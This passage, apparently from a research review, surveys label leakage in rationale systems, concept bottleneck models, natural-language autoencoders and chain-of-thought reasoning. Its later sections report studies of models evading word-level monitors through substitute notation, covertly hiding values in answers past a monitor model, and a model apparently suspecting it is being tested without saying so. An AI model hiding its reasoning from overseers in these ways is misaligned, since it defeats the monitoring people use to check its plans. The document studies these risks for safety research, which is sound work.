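Liu and colleagues tested the method on six text datasets and two graph datasets. It outperformed recent rationale systems, and its selections were closer to the ones people had marked. This agreement suggests that the method removes crude codes, but it can't show that the selector has stopped choosing sensible words to match a verdict.

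Other methods make a code harder to use but don't try to detect it. In folded rationalization, the selector and predictor share one text encoder, which makes it harder for the predictor to develop its own representation of a few uninformative words. Noise injection mixes random words into the rationale during training, which makes a lone full stop an unreliable signal. Neither change prevents the selector from basing its choice on words it leaves out of the rationale, and a selector can overcome moderate noise by repeating its signal across several words.

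### Replacing hidden features with random values

Hide&Seek, the system of Ellinson and colleagues, removes the blanks. Most systems replace a hidden feature with zero, which tells the predictor that the selector hid it. Hide&Seek puts in a random value drawn from the data, so that a hidden temperature looks like any other temperature. The predictor receives

zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ

for each feature j, where xⱼ is the true value, x̂ⱼ is the random one, and the mask entry mⱼ can be any number from 0 to 1. Because the mask changes smoothly, the selector and predictor can train together by ordinary gradient descent. The penalty on the mask starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so the system learns to predict before it learns to be brief.

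In the eleven-feature tasks with a deciding feature, Hide&Seek typically selected that feature in 100% of cases, about twice as often as INVASE. It found 97% to 99% of all relevant features, and 3% to 4% of its selections were irrelevant. A run took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

When features are correlated, a randomly drawn value may not fit the values around it, which could reveal that it is random. Ellinson and colleagues repeated the test with correlations of up to 0.9 between every pair of features. Hide&Seek still selected the deciding feature more than 99.4% of the time. It did less well on real credit records with artificial labels, where 28% to 39% of its selections in the three tasks with a deciding feature were irrelevant.

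Ellinson and colleagues also argue that leakage would be impossible in an idealised version where the mask contains only ones and zeros and hidden features are replaced with random values drawn to fit the features shown. The predictor's input would then have the same distribution as the original data, so the predictor couldn't distinguish replaced values from real ones. But they treat the set of shown features as fixed, whereas a selector chooses it after reading the input.

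A selector can leak the label even when the predictor cannot tell which values are real. Suppose the input is two independent fair bits, where the first is the label and the second is noise. The selector always replaces the first bit with a coin toss. It keeps the second bit if that bit equals the label and otherwise replaces it with another coin toss. The second bit that reaches the predictor then matches the label 75% of the time, compared with 50% in the original data. All four combinations of bits remain equally common, so the predictor cannot distinguish real values from replacements.

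Training is unlikely to find this code, because showing the first bit would give perfect predictions with only a slightly larger penalty. Random replacement therefore removes the easiest code, in which a blank itself carries meaning, but it cannot rule out every code.

The smooth mask also weakens the claim that a prediction depends only on the features shown. Hide&Seek counts a feature as selected if its mask entry is above 0.5. A feature with an entry of 0.4 counts as hidden, but the predictor still receives 40% of its value mixed with 60% noise. For the normally distributed features in the artificial data, that mixture has a correlation of about 0.55 with the true value. The penalty pushes small entries towards zero but doesn't guarantee that they reach it.

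### Revealing one feature at a time

SUWR, short for "sequential unmasking without reversion", starts from the condition for a leak-free selector, that the probability of each selection may depend only on the values in that selection. It isn't enough to score every possible rationale by its own values and then rescale the scores so that they add up to 1. The total used for rescaling includes the scores of all the other rationales, which depend on hidden values. Oosterhuis and colleagues avoid this problem by building the rationale in steps:

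1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Use the visible values, if there are any, to compute a probability of stopping, and draw at random whether to stop.
3. If the process continues, use the same visible values to choose one or more further features, and reveal them.
4. Repeat until the process stops or reaches a fixed number of steps, without ever hiding a feature again. Then predict the label from the visible values.

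To see why this cannot leak, suppose the final rationale shows c and a. SUWR may have selected c before any of the input was revealed, then selected a based on c, and then stopped based on both. The probability of this sequence is a product of factors that depend only on c and a, so changing b cannot affect it. The same is true if SUWR selected a first and then c. The total probability of the rationale is the sum of these two probabilities, so it doesn't depend on b either.

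The rule against hiding features again is essential because a process that revealed c, used it to choose between a and b, and then hid c would be the encoding selector from the three-bit example. SUWR may use c to decide what to reveal next, but it must keep c in the rationale.

In SUWR, changing a hidden value affects neither the prediction nor the probability of any step that led to it. This guarantee is much stronger than that of ordinary select-then-predict systems, in which a hidden word can still change the mask. The order of the steps also shows how the system reached its answer.

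### What a leak-free selector gives up

In the example with the sum of two bits, the leaking selector in the earlier table shows 0.75 bits on average and lets the predictor identify every label. SUWR has to show more bits or leave some labels uncertain, because all four inputs look the same to it before it reveals anything. The table lists some of SUWR's options.

| What SUWR reveals | Bits shown on average | Correct labels |
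|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% |
| Always x₁ | 1 | 50% |
| x₁, and then x₂ only if x₁ = 1 | 1.5 | 75% |
| Always both | 2 | 100% |

Knowing one bit leaves two equally likely sums, so the sum is certain only when both bits are shown. A leak-free selector limited to an average of 0.75 bits does best by showing both bits in a random 37.5% of cases and nothing in the rest, which gets 69% of the labels right. The leaking selector's other 31 percentage points of accuracy come from the code.

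Oosterhuis and colleagues compute such limits for larger problems by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear function under linear constraints. A leak-free selector must give a rationale the same probability for every input that shares its visible values, so each possible rationale, including its values, needs only one unknown probability. The best prediction for each rationale is a known average, so the function to minimise is a weighted sum of these probabilities. The constraints are that, for every complete input, the probabilities of all its possible rationales add up to 1.

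The two-bit example has nine unknowns: one for showing nothing, four for showing a single bit and four for showing both. With ten bits, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, unknowns and 1,024 constraints. The method also requires the exact probability of every input and label. It is therefore useful for finding what leak-free selection can achieve in small artificial problems, but it can't handle images or text.

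### How SUWR performs

The first experiment uses ten fair bits in five pairs. The label is the square of the number of pairs in which both bits are 1. If the first bit of a pair is 0, the second doesn't matter, so a selector that adapts to each input can select fewer features. Oosterhuis and colleagues trained and tested every system on all 1,024 possible inputs and compared the results with the limit from linear programming.

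L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, another system that selects features for each input, all exceeded the limit, which proves that they leaked. TabNet predicted every label correctly from two bits, although two bits can settle at most two of the five pairs. SUWR stayed close to the limit without exceeding it. Exceeding the limit is unusually clear evidence of leakage because it depends on neither a trained evaluator nor anyone's judgement of which features look relevant.

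On the eleven-feature data, SUWR selected the deciding feature in every case. The table compares its AUROC on new data with the best result among the same four systems and with the AUROC of a predictor given exactly the relevant features.

| Version of the task | SUWR | Best of the other four | Relevant features given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.810 | 0.792 | 0.818 |
| Second | 0.816 | 0.791 | 0.823 |
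| Third | 0.896 | 0.877 | 0.902 |

SUWR did better than the other methods even though they can use codes. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that a system that can leak has more ways to overfit, so its codes help on training data but not on new data. They did not test this explanation directly. However, 20% of the features SUWR chose in the first version were irrelevant, compared with about 10% for INVASE.

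The third experiment used handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. SUWR was more accurate than REAL-X for a given number of pixels or patches. It was also more accurate than a system that shows the same positions for every image, although on digits this advantage almost disappeared beyond thirty pixels. On clothing, SUWR was more accurate with six patches than the fixed selection was with ten.

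Some of SUWR's explanations look odd but are informative. It recognised a pair of trousers from two patches, and a bag from three patches on its edges and an empty one at the top. It also identified a 3 after revealing a blank patch where an 8 would have had ink, and when the researchers filled this patch with grey, the prediction changed to 8. In many other systems a blank patch would look like a code for the label, but here its value was the evidence.

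### The cost of not looking ahead

SUWR chooses its first feature before seeing any of the input. It can learn which feature is most useful on average, but it must make this first choice with the same probabilities for every input. This causes little trouble in a table of patient data, where the first choice might be a troponin value. In an image, the first choice might be a patch near the centre.

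Free text is harder for SUWR because the most important word can be almost anywhere. Suppose one word in a 100-word review determines the label, its position is random, and the other words give no hint of where it is. SUWR would have to reveal 50.5 words on average to find it, and all of them would stay in the rationale. An ordinary selector would read the whole review and show only that word. Real text does offer hints, such as headings and the start of a sentence, but Oosterhuis and colleagues tested SUWR only on tables and images.

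Each step requires another run of the selector. On images, the researchers allowed up to 50 steps, and for images of clothing they revealed a block of nine pixels at each step. Revealing more at once saves computation but adds features the predictor may not need.

Part of this drawback may be unavoidable. Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every leak-free selector if all combinations of feature values can occur, but they could complete the argument only for two binary features. If some combinations never occur, SUWR can miss good solutions. For example, suppose that in every input, exactly one of three bits is 1. Showing only that bit leaks nothing, because its value already implies that the other two are 0. SUWR can't always do this, since it may reveal a 0 first and must then keep it.

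### Guarantees and incentives

SUWR's guarantee holds regardless of how well the system is trained, because it follows from the order in which the system reads its input. Anyone can check it by inspecting the procedure, without estimating a probability or training an evaluator. A poorly trained SUWR will choose useless features, but its choice still won't depend on the features it leaves out.

The other remedies try to remove the training reward for leaking the label, so they depend on the details of the objective. REAL-X shows a deciding feature when the penalty is low and drops it when the penalty rises. A selector that encodes the label can fully satisfy complement control. The proof for the class-wise game assumes ideal players and independent words. With more training, a selector may also learn a code it had not learned earlier, as the lemmas on joint training suggest.

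Incentives still have an advantage where evidence is hard to locate, because the selector can read the whole input before choosing. For a long review, a few well-chosen words that leak slightly may be a more useful rationale than a leak-free one that includes half the text. A developer who accepts the leak still needs to measure it. For a decision based on a few dozen recorded facts, such as a credit application, the leak-free design has a much smaller drawback, and a customer who wants to dispute the decision can see every fact that influenced it.

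## Leaks in explanations written by language models and in other intermediate outputs

SUWR and the other remedies require a developer to control how the selector is trained or what it reads. Someone who asks a large language model to quote the evidence for its answer has no such control. The model has read the whole input and can choose its quotations on any basis.

### Asking a language model for its evidence

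*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* tested what happens in this case with Llama 3, a general-purpose model from 2024. The researchers wrote short reviews that used one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for a film, and ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The ending is a control-flow feature because it determines which adjective describes the film. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and the words that mattered, and told it to include every word it had based its selection on.

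On more than 70% of the data, Llama 3 quoted the adjective that described the film but left out the ending. In one review, the day was "resplendent" and the film "hollow". Llama 3 quoted only "hollow" when the review ended with "that is it", and only "resplendent" when the ending swapped the two adjectives. Its choice of adjective therefore reveals the ending, even though the word itself contains no information about it.

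The researchers scored the five most common selections with STRIPE-X and obtained −2.78, below the −0.69 threshold that indicates encoding. Because the penalty for encoding has a weight of 20, a small leak can produce this score. If the EVAL-X part of the score was between −0.69 (a guess) and 0 (a perfect prediction), the selection supplied about 0.15 to 0.20 bits about the label, close to the 0.15 bits in the three-bit example.

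Nobody had trained Llama 3 together with a second model that read its quotations, so the omission can't be a code that two networks developed jointly. Llama 3 may have quoted the words that express an opinion, as many people would. It also had the whole review available when it judged the sentiment, so its prediction didn't depend on the quotations alone. Select-then-predict systems guarantee that the prediction depends only on the selected text, but even a complete set of quotations from Llama 3 would not. The readers of such explanations are people, or smaller models that developers train on them. A smaller model could learn to ignore the ending because the explanations never mention it.

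Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 to quote evidence from documents in which people had already marked it. When GPT-4 judged a scientific claim correctly, the overlap between its quotations and the marked passages had an average F1 score of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 when it judged a claim wrongly. Quotations can therefore help a reader notice a wrong verdict. But the comparison doesn't test for encoding, and an omission like Llama 3's could easily go undetected, because people might also mark only "hollow".

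Passages marked by people can also leak the label. In the same study, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a Wikipedia comment was a personal attack 91.7% of the time when it was given only the marked passages, compared with 77.7% when it was given the full comment. But people had marked passages only in comments they considered attacks, so the presence of a marked passage alone may have revealed the label.

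### Rationales in the model's own words

A free-text rationale is an explanation that a model writes in its own words instead of quoting the input. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives an example from a task in which a system decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence describes a laughing child in a swing with a woman behind her, and the second describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The correct label is "neutral", and the human rationale is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

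This is a good reason, but the words "does not imply" also let a reader who has seen neither sentence guess the label. The rationale "the first sentence does not imply the second" would reveal the label just as clearly without giving any reason for it.

The definition of encoding is hard to apply to free-text explanations because it separates the selected content from the decision to select it. In free text, the writer chooses every word, so no fixed content can be held constant. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* leaves extending its tests to free text for future work.

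Simulatability, a common measure of a rationale's quality, is how much better a reader predicts the answer from the input and the rationale together than from the input alone. A rationale that just states the answer scores very well, so Hase and colleagues (2020) proposed a version that adjusts for leakage. They first check whether a model can predict the answer from the rationale alone. They then calculate the improvement in prediction separately for the rationales that allow this and those that don't, and average the two results with equal weight.

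Suppose that 80 of 100 rationales reveal the answer and raise the reader's accuracy by 50 percentage points, while the other 20 don't help at all. The ordinary measure is 40 points, and the adjusted one is 25. The adjustment stops rationales that reveal the answer from dominating the average, but it doesn't show whether a particular rationale also explains the answer. The rationale about the child in the swing would probably count as leaking.

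### Why rationale-only pipelines suit reasoning poorly

A developer could try to make free-text rationales faithful by construction, using one model to write the rationale and another to predict the answer from it. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested such pipelines on the sentence task and on common-sense questions. They trained the two models separately on human-written rationales, so the models could not develop a private code.

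The design assumes that a rationale contains everything needed for the answer. A test of this assumption compared a reader given only the human rationales with a reader also given the original input. For the common-sense questions, both readers saw the answer options.

| Task | Accuracy from the rationale alone | Accuracy with the input added |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sentences | 97.7% | 98.7% |
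| Common-sense questions, three options | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Common-sense questions, five options | 68.6% | 80.8% |

One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The rationale is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. This makes sense when read with the question, but the second model in the pipeline isn't given the question. The gap is much smaller on the sentence task, probably because its annotators were told to write rationales that made sense on their own.

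Rationales written by the models did worse. On the five-option questions, the reader reached 45.5% accuracy with the pipeline's rationales and 53.2% with those of a model that produced the answer and the rationale together. Wiegreffe and colleagues take the difference as evidence that a writer needs to learn the answers to write good rationales. But a writer that knows the answer can also reveal it more easily, so we can't tell from the reader's accuracy which rationales explain more. Both kinds of rationale reduced the accuracy of a reader that already had the question, by 12.8 and 6.1 points respectively.

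Restricting the reader to the rationale lowers the reader's accuracy on tasks that require reasoning. If a developer rewarded the writer for the reader's accuracy, the writer could most easily recover the lost accuracy by putting the answer in the rationale.

Most systems avoid this drawback by using one model to produce both the answer and the rationale, so no separate reader computes the answer from the text. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that in such a model, noise in the input affected the answers and rationales in similar ways, and both depended on similar parts of the input. Faithful rationales should show both patterns, but these patterns do not prove that the model used the stated reasons.

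### Scores for concepts that people have named

A concept bottleneck model also produces a readable output between the input and the answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one network scores an input for concepts such as "bone spurs", and a label predictor uses only these scores to estimate how severe a patient's arthritis is. Developers can train the two networks jointly, train the concept network first and then the label predictor on its scores, or train the label predictor separately on the true concepts. A doctor can read the scores and correct a wrong one, which may change the prediction.

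A concept such as "bone spurs" is either present or absent, but many of these models pass the label predictor a probability (a soft score). Scores of 0.02 and 0.04 both mean "almost certainly absent", yet the label predictor can treat them differently. The scores can therefore carry information unrelated to the concept.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this leakage with handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit was odd or even, using only scores for the concepts "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always absent and gave no information about the answer. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, the label predictor should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

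Joint training can't explain this result, because the researchers trained the concept network first, without the odd and even labels. Each soft score depends on how close an image lies to the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it also reflects the digit's general shape. The "is 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position was enough to tell odd from even digits with 86% accuracy. The label predictor learned to use a side effect of the scores, much as Rong and colleagues' network classified photographs from masks that no one had trained to reveal the class.

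Joint training makes the leak larger. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent numbers and defined the label as whether at least two were positive. The model had concept scores for only the first two numbers. If exactly one of these is positive, the label depends on the third, so even perfect knowledge of the two concepts gives an AUROC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two scores also encoded information about the third number.

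*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) had already found that jointly trained models predict far better from a single concept than its true value allows, while separately trained models predict about as well as the true value allows. The digit experiment shows that separate training doesn't always prevent the leak.

A more direct remedy is to round each score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on two artificial datasets whose concepts gave no information about the label. Accuracy was still high with unrounded scores, but rounding brought it down to about 50%, as it should. However, rounding doesn't always end the leak. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about an image.

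Rounding concept scores to yes or no reduced accuracy only slightly in recent comparisons. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026), accuracy at identifying bird species was 67.5% with soft scores and 67.3% with yes-or-no concepts. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, the figures were 39.3% and 38.0%. Park's model, which also uses yes-or-no concepts but learns which ones tend to occur together, reached 72.4% on the birds and 40.0% on the photographs. Park reports that this model doesn't leak, but it averages its prediction over possible combinations of concepts, weighted by their probabilities, so small differences in those probabilities can still affect the answer.

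### Measuring and tolerating concept leakage

Leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so developers can easily miss it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) looks for it in the concepts that should matter least. It orders the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. It then predicts the label from the first concept, the first two and so on, using either the true values or the model's scores. If the scores allow better predictions than the true values do, they leak. The measure averages the gap between the two over these sets of concepts.

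Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines the same problem in terms of information. A concept score leaks if it provides more information about the label than the true concept does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the average excess for four designs. It was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, and 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs with richer representations of each concept. The fourth design averaged 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so a leakage score near zero is not evidence that the concepts explain the prediction.

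Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are rarely complete. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if its list omits "scales", but leakage can make up for the missing concept. The model can still respond correctly when a user corrects a listed concept, if training rewards accurate predictions after such corrections.

This defence is reasonable for someone who wants accurate predictions and the ability to correct them, but it helps less if a patient wants to know why the model reached a diagnosis. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions if the list of concepts is incomplete. But if a model passes on only the listed concepts, its user at least knows that nothing else reached the label predictor, though the model may be less accurate.

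### Putting a model's internal state into words

In a natural-language autoencoder, the writer and the reader train together. The purpose is to describe what a language model represents internally. At each position in a text, the model computes a long list of numbers, known as an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two further models to translate activations into words and back:

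1. The writer receives an activation h and produces a short description z.
2. The reader receives only the description and outputs an estimate r(z) of the activation.
3. Training rewards the writer with −‖h − r(z)‖², so smaller errors earn more, and adjusts the reader to reduce the same error.

Both start as copies of the model under study. They are first trained on summaries of texts written by Anthropic's Claude, so that the writer produces readable English from the start. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

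People and automated auditors then read the descriptions to learn what a model has not written down. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without mentioning this in its output. But the reward depends only on what the reader can reconstruct, much as the objective of L2X depends only on what its predictor can infer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their objective requires the descriptions to be readable or true.

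### Why a good reconstruction does not confirm each claim

A description typically makes several claims but receives a single score, so a false claim that the reader ignores doesn't lower the score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested 1,517 specific claims from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each test changed one claim to a false alternative and repeated the reconstruction. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse, though this is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. The reconstruction still worked when the description was paraphrased but failed when the content words were missing, so it seems to depend more on the general subject of the text than on particular facts.

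A true claim can also fail to improve the score. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, prove this for activations scaled to length 1. If μ is the average of all the activations that a description could refer to, the smallest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The four directions average to zero, so the error is 2. The true description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero, so the error stays at 2 and the writer gains nothing by including it.

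Unsupported claims are common. Lek and colleagues checked the descriptions from four released autoencoders against the texts that produced the activations, and between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. In autoencoders they trained themselves, this share rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial but roughly constant rate of false claims in their own autoencoders. The two groups used different models and judges, so the rise may not be general, but neither found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

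In a more extreme test, the post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* compares an autoencoder trained in the usual way with one started from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After training, 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims were implausible, yet it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the first. One possible reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which matters a lot for the reconstruction. Another is that the reader had learned what the false statements stood for.

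### Testing for a private code

Dingeto found codes of this second kind in small artificial experiments, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the writer produced false statements that the reconstruction depended on. When Dingeto replaced the reader with one that had never trained on that writer's descriptions, the share of these false statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. The replacement reader serves the same purpose as the evaluator in EVAL-X.

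Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the Claude autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so they found little evidence of hidden messages. The test works well for codes that depend on exact wording, but it can miss a code made of false claims, such as "the mirror is red" standing for something else, because a good paraphrase preserves the claim and therefore the code. The results don't rule out the kind of code that Dingeto found, though they don't suggest that the Claude autoencoders use one either.

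Despite their errors, the descriptions contain real information. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that had been trained separately to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. When the models were given identical prompts containing none of the secret words, the descriptions named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The writer can't have taken the word from these prompts, so the word must have come from the activation.

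### Rewarding true claims

Checking claims during training can reduce false ones. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used another language model to reward claims that the text confirmed and penalise those it contradicted. Doing this for only the last 50 training steps made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague, presumably because vague claims are harder to refute.

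Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make the descriptions less useful. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how a model had solved a mathematics problem and when a book had been written, even though reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that details useful for reconstruction displaced details useful to an auditor.

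Lek and colleagues change the reconstruction task instead. Their reader receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and tries to remove the noise. Knowing that the activation is "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out the vertical directions that the noisy copy leaves possible. On three models, this method kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of unsupported claims. It still doesn't check claims against the text, so it can reward false statements that help the reader.

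Checking descriptions against the text can't settle the claims that interest auditors most, such as the claim that a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should affect this suspicion. When they made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often or equally often. When they altered the model's activations to strengthen or weaken its representation of being in a test, the mentions rose or fell accordingly. This is evidence that the descriptions reflect the suspicion in general, but it doesn't confirm that any single description is correct.

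## Whether language models can hide reasoning in a chain of thought

In Dingeto's small experiments, a writer and a reader that trained together came to rely on false statements that stood for something else. A language model is both the writer and the reader of its chain of thought, because it generates each word from everything it has written so far. People also read the text to find out how the model reached its answer. Training often rewards only that answer, so the reward doesn't depend on whether a person would understand the text correctly. L2X learned to identify digits from a single pixel under similar conditions.

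### How a chain of thought differs from a rationale

An early post, *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, argued that a model could come to encode hidden information in its chain of thought without any attempt to deceive. "I'm hungry" and "I could use a snack" mean roughly the same thing, so the choice between them can encode other information. Developers might sample many chains of thought and train the model on those that end in a right answer. Some arbitrary wordings will happen to correlate with right answers, and training will make them more common. Liu and colleagues explain the full-stop code in rationales similarly.

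Commenters on the post doubted that training would favour such a code, because developers often penalise a model for departing from the word probabilities it had before training. If two phrasings were equally likely, using the choice between them to carry one bit of information adds one bit to this penalty, even if a person sees no difference in meaning. The post's author replied that hiding information in such choices still incurs the smallest penalty. A phrase that the original model used only 1% of the time would add 6.6 bits.

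Another commenter wondered what a model would gain by hiding something it could simply write down. This is the stronger objection, because a selector can only point to words in the review, while a language model can state its findings openly. A code therefore gives a language model no advantage unless something discourages open statements, as when a developer penalises certain content in the chain of thought. The same commenter expected more trouble where a model reads a passage, takes notes, and later answers questions from the notes alone, which is very close to select-then-predict.

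But a model that can still consult the question doesn't need to encode the label in its chain of thought, because it could work the label out anyway. *The Illusion of Test-Time Reasoning in Multimodal Retrieval* (Lee, 2026) studied five models that write a chain of thought before they turn an input, such as a video, into a list of numbers for search. Removing the chain made the results only slightly worse, and replacing it with short texts worked better than the models' own reasoning. The chain affected the results mainly through the information it carried about the answer, much as a rationale code does.

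When a problem takes more steps than the model can carry out internally, the model must write intermediate results in the text and read each one back to compute the next. To hide its reasoning on such a problem, it would have to encode those results as well as the answer, whereas the selector in the pneumonia example only has to transmit a finished diagnosis.

### Unfaithful, encoded and steganographic text

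*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes four behaviours that people often confuse when discussing hidden reasoning.

| Behaviour | What the text contributes | How it looks to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful reasoning | Reasons that did not produce the answer | An ordinary argument |
| Steganographic messaging | Information the model already had | Innocent text about something else |
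| Encoded reasoning | The steps of a computation | Unreadable, with no attempt to look innocent |
| Steganographic reasoning | The steps of a computation | Innocent text about something else |

The codes in extractive rationales correspond to messaging, because the selector classifies the input before it chooses what to show, and its choice then conveys the label. A chain of thought can be unfaithful without containing a code, because a model can reach an answer for one reason and write down another without encoding the real reason in the text.

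The distinction between encoded and steganographic reasoning matters for one safety argument. Some harmful plans would presumably take so much reasoning that a model could not carry them out without writing some of it down. If no such reasoning appears in the chain of thought, we can infer that the model isn't pursuing such a plan. A reader would at least notice that encoded reasoning was unreadable, but steganographic reasoning would look like a complete and harmless train of thought, so the inference would fail.

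### When training penalises particular words

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when developers penalize a model for stating things openly in its chain of thought. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The reward was a score for the right answer minus a penalty for certain strings in the chain of thought. The researchers chose strings that the model would normally need for the task and used a simple program to search for them.

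When researchers penalised a model with three billion parameters for using an asterisk in a multiplication task, it wrote "times" instead. When they penalised that word and several alternatives, the model switched to another notation. With about 70 terms forbidden, it used a character that looks almost the same as an asterisk.

In the second task, the model had to name the final side of a coin, given its starting side and whether each flip changed it. With "heads", "tails" and their initials penalised, the model from one run wrote "R" and "L" instead. To test whether the model used these letters, Skaf and colleagues started its chain of thought with a fixed letter for the first flip. Accuracy fell from 98% to 55% or 56%, depending on the letter, but stayed at 98% when they started the line without a letter. A fixed letter should be wrong for about half the problems, and an error at the first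 flip carries through to the last, so we should expect roughly this drop if the model relied completely on the letters.

The researchers had trouble getting this result. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, which describes the same experiments, reports that the model both solved the problems and avoided the penalty in only one of three final runs on the coin task. When the prompt suggested a substitution, the model learned to use it quickly and consistently, so the difficulty seems to have been finding a code rather than using one.

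The third task asked about the beliefs of characters in short stories, and the penalty applied to the characters' names. A larger model learned to use substitutes, such as nicknames, and did the same for names that appeared only in the test stories, so it had learned something more general than a list of replacements. Skaf and colleagues did not repeat the fixed-letter test here, and the model could already do the task reasonably well before training. But its accuracy dropped when names almost disappeared from the text and recovered as the substitutes became common, which suggests that the substitutes helped.

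### Whether substitution counts as steganography

Skaf and colleagues call reasoning steganographic if a monitor can't detect it and the model uses the specific words it has written. The coin task meets both conditions, but only because the monitor was a program that searched for particular strings. They acknowledge that a stronger monitor might detect what a weaker one misses.

Schulz and colleagues object that the reasoning stayed legible and was never hidden in innocent text. A person who read "Flip 1: R" and "Flip 2: L" could easily guess that the letters recorded the state of the coin. The case for hidden reasoning is even weaker in several other runs, where the model used "S" and "D". A commenter on *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* suggested that these letters may simply stand for "same" and "different", and that the same model might have detected this if the researchers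 had used it as the monitor.

The objection seems right if "steganography" keeps its usual meaning, which requires that the hiding itself go unnoticed. By that standard, the coin task shows at most encoded reasoning, and writing "times" for an asterisk is hardly a code. Other definitions avoid the question of legibility. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), for example, measures steganography by its effects on behaviour.

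The finding matters under either name because penalising the words changed the wording but not the procedure. Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined selector fails in a similar way, since it has learned not to show "Iran" but still uses the word to decide. The experiments don't show a model reasoning through text that a competent reader would take to be about something else.

### Combining the two skills

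Schulz and colleagues tested whether a model can hide reasoning in its answer. They gave it an ordinary request and a hidden task that had to be solved step by step. The model was to answer the request while recording each intermediate result of the hidden task in features of the answer that did not affect its meaning. They also tested messaging, in which the prompt supplied the values to record so the model had nothing to compute, and encoded reasoning, in which the model could write its steps without disguising them.

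The researchers switched off the models' chains of thought and looked for the behaviour in the visible answers, because models have limited control over their chains of thought and a failure there might have shown only that. Another model, GPT-5-mini, monitored the answers without being told how the values were hidden. It rated each answer from 1 to 10 for whether it contained material that served no purpose for the request, and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or less as covert.

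One hidden task was a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups and a series of moves rearranges them. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer of fixed size can't follow this game over long sequences without writing down where the ball is. The other was to add numbers and keep only the remainder after division by 2 or 3. A transformer can do this internally, so a right answer on this task is weaker evidence that the model used the text to get it.

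Eight frontier models first tried the tasks after seeing only instructions and two examples. Several could accurately and covertly hide values they were given. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 87% of the values right with an average suspicion rating of 1.2. When the models had to compute the values themselves, the first few were right and the rest were no better than guesses. Schulz and colleagues infer that the models worked out the first steps internally and then wrote them down, which is messaging rather than reasoning in the text. In the shell game, hidden text made no model more accurate than it was without written reasoning, and encoded reasoning helped only GPT-5.5.

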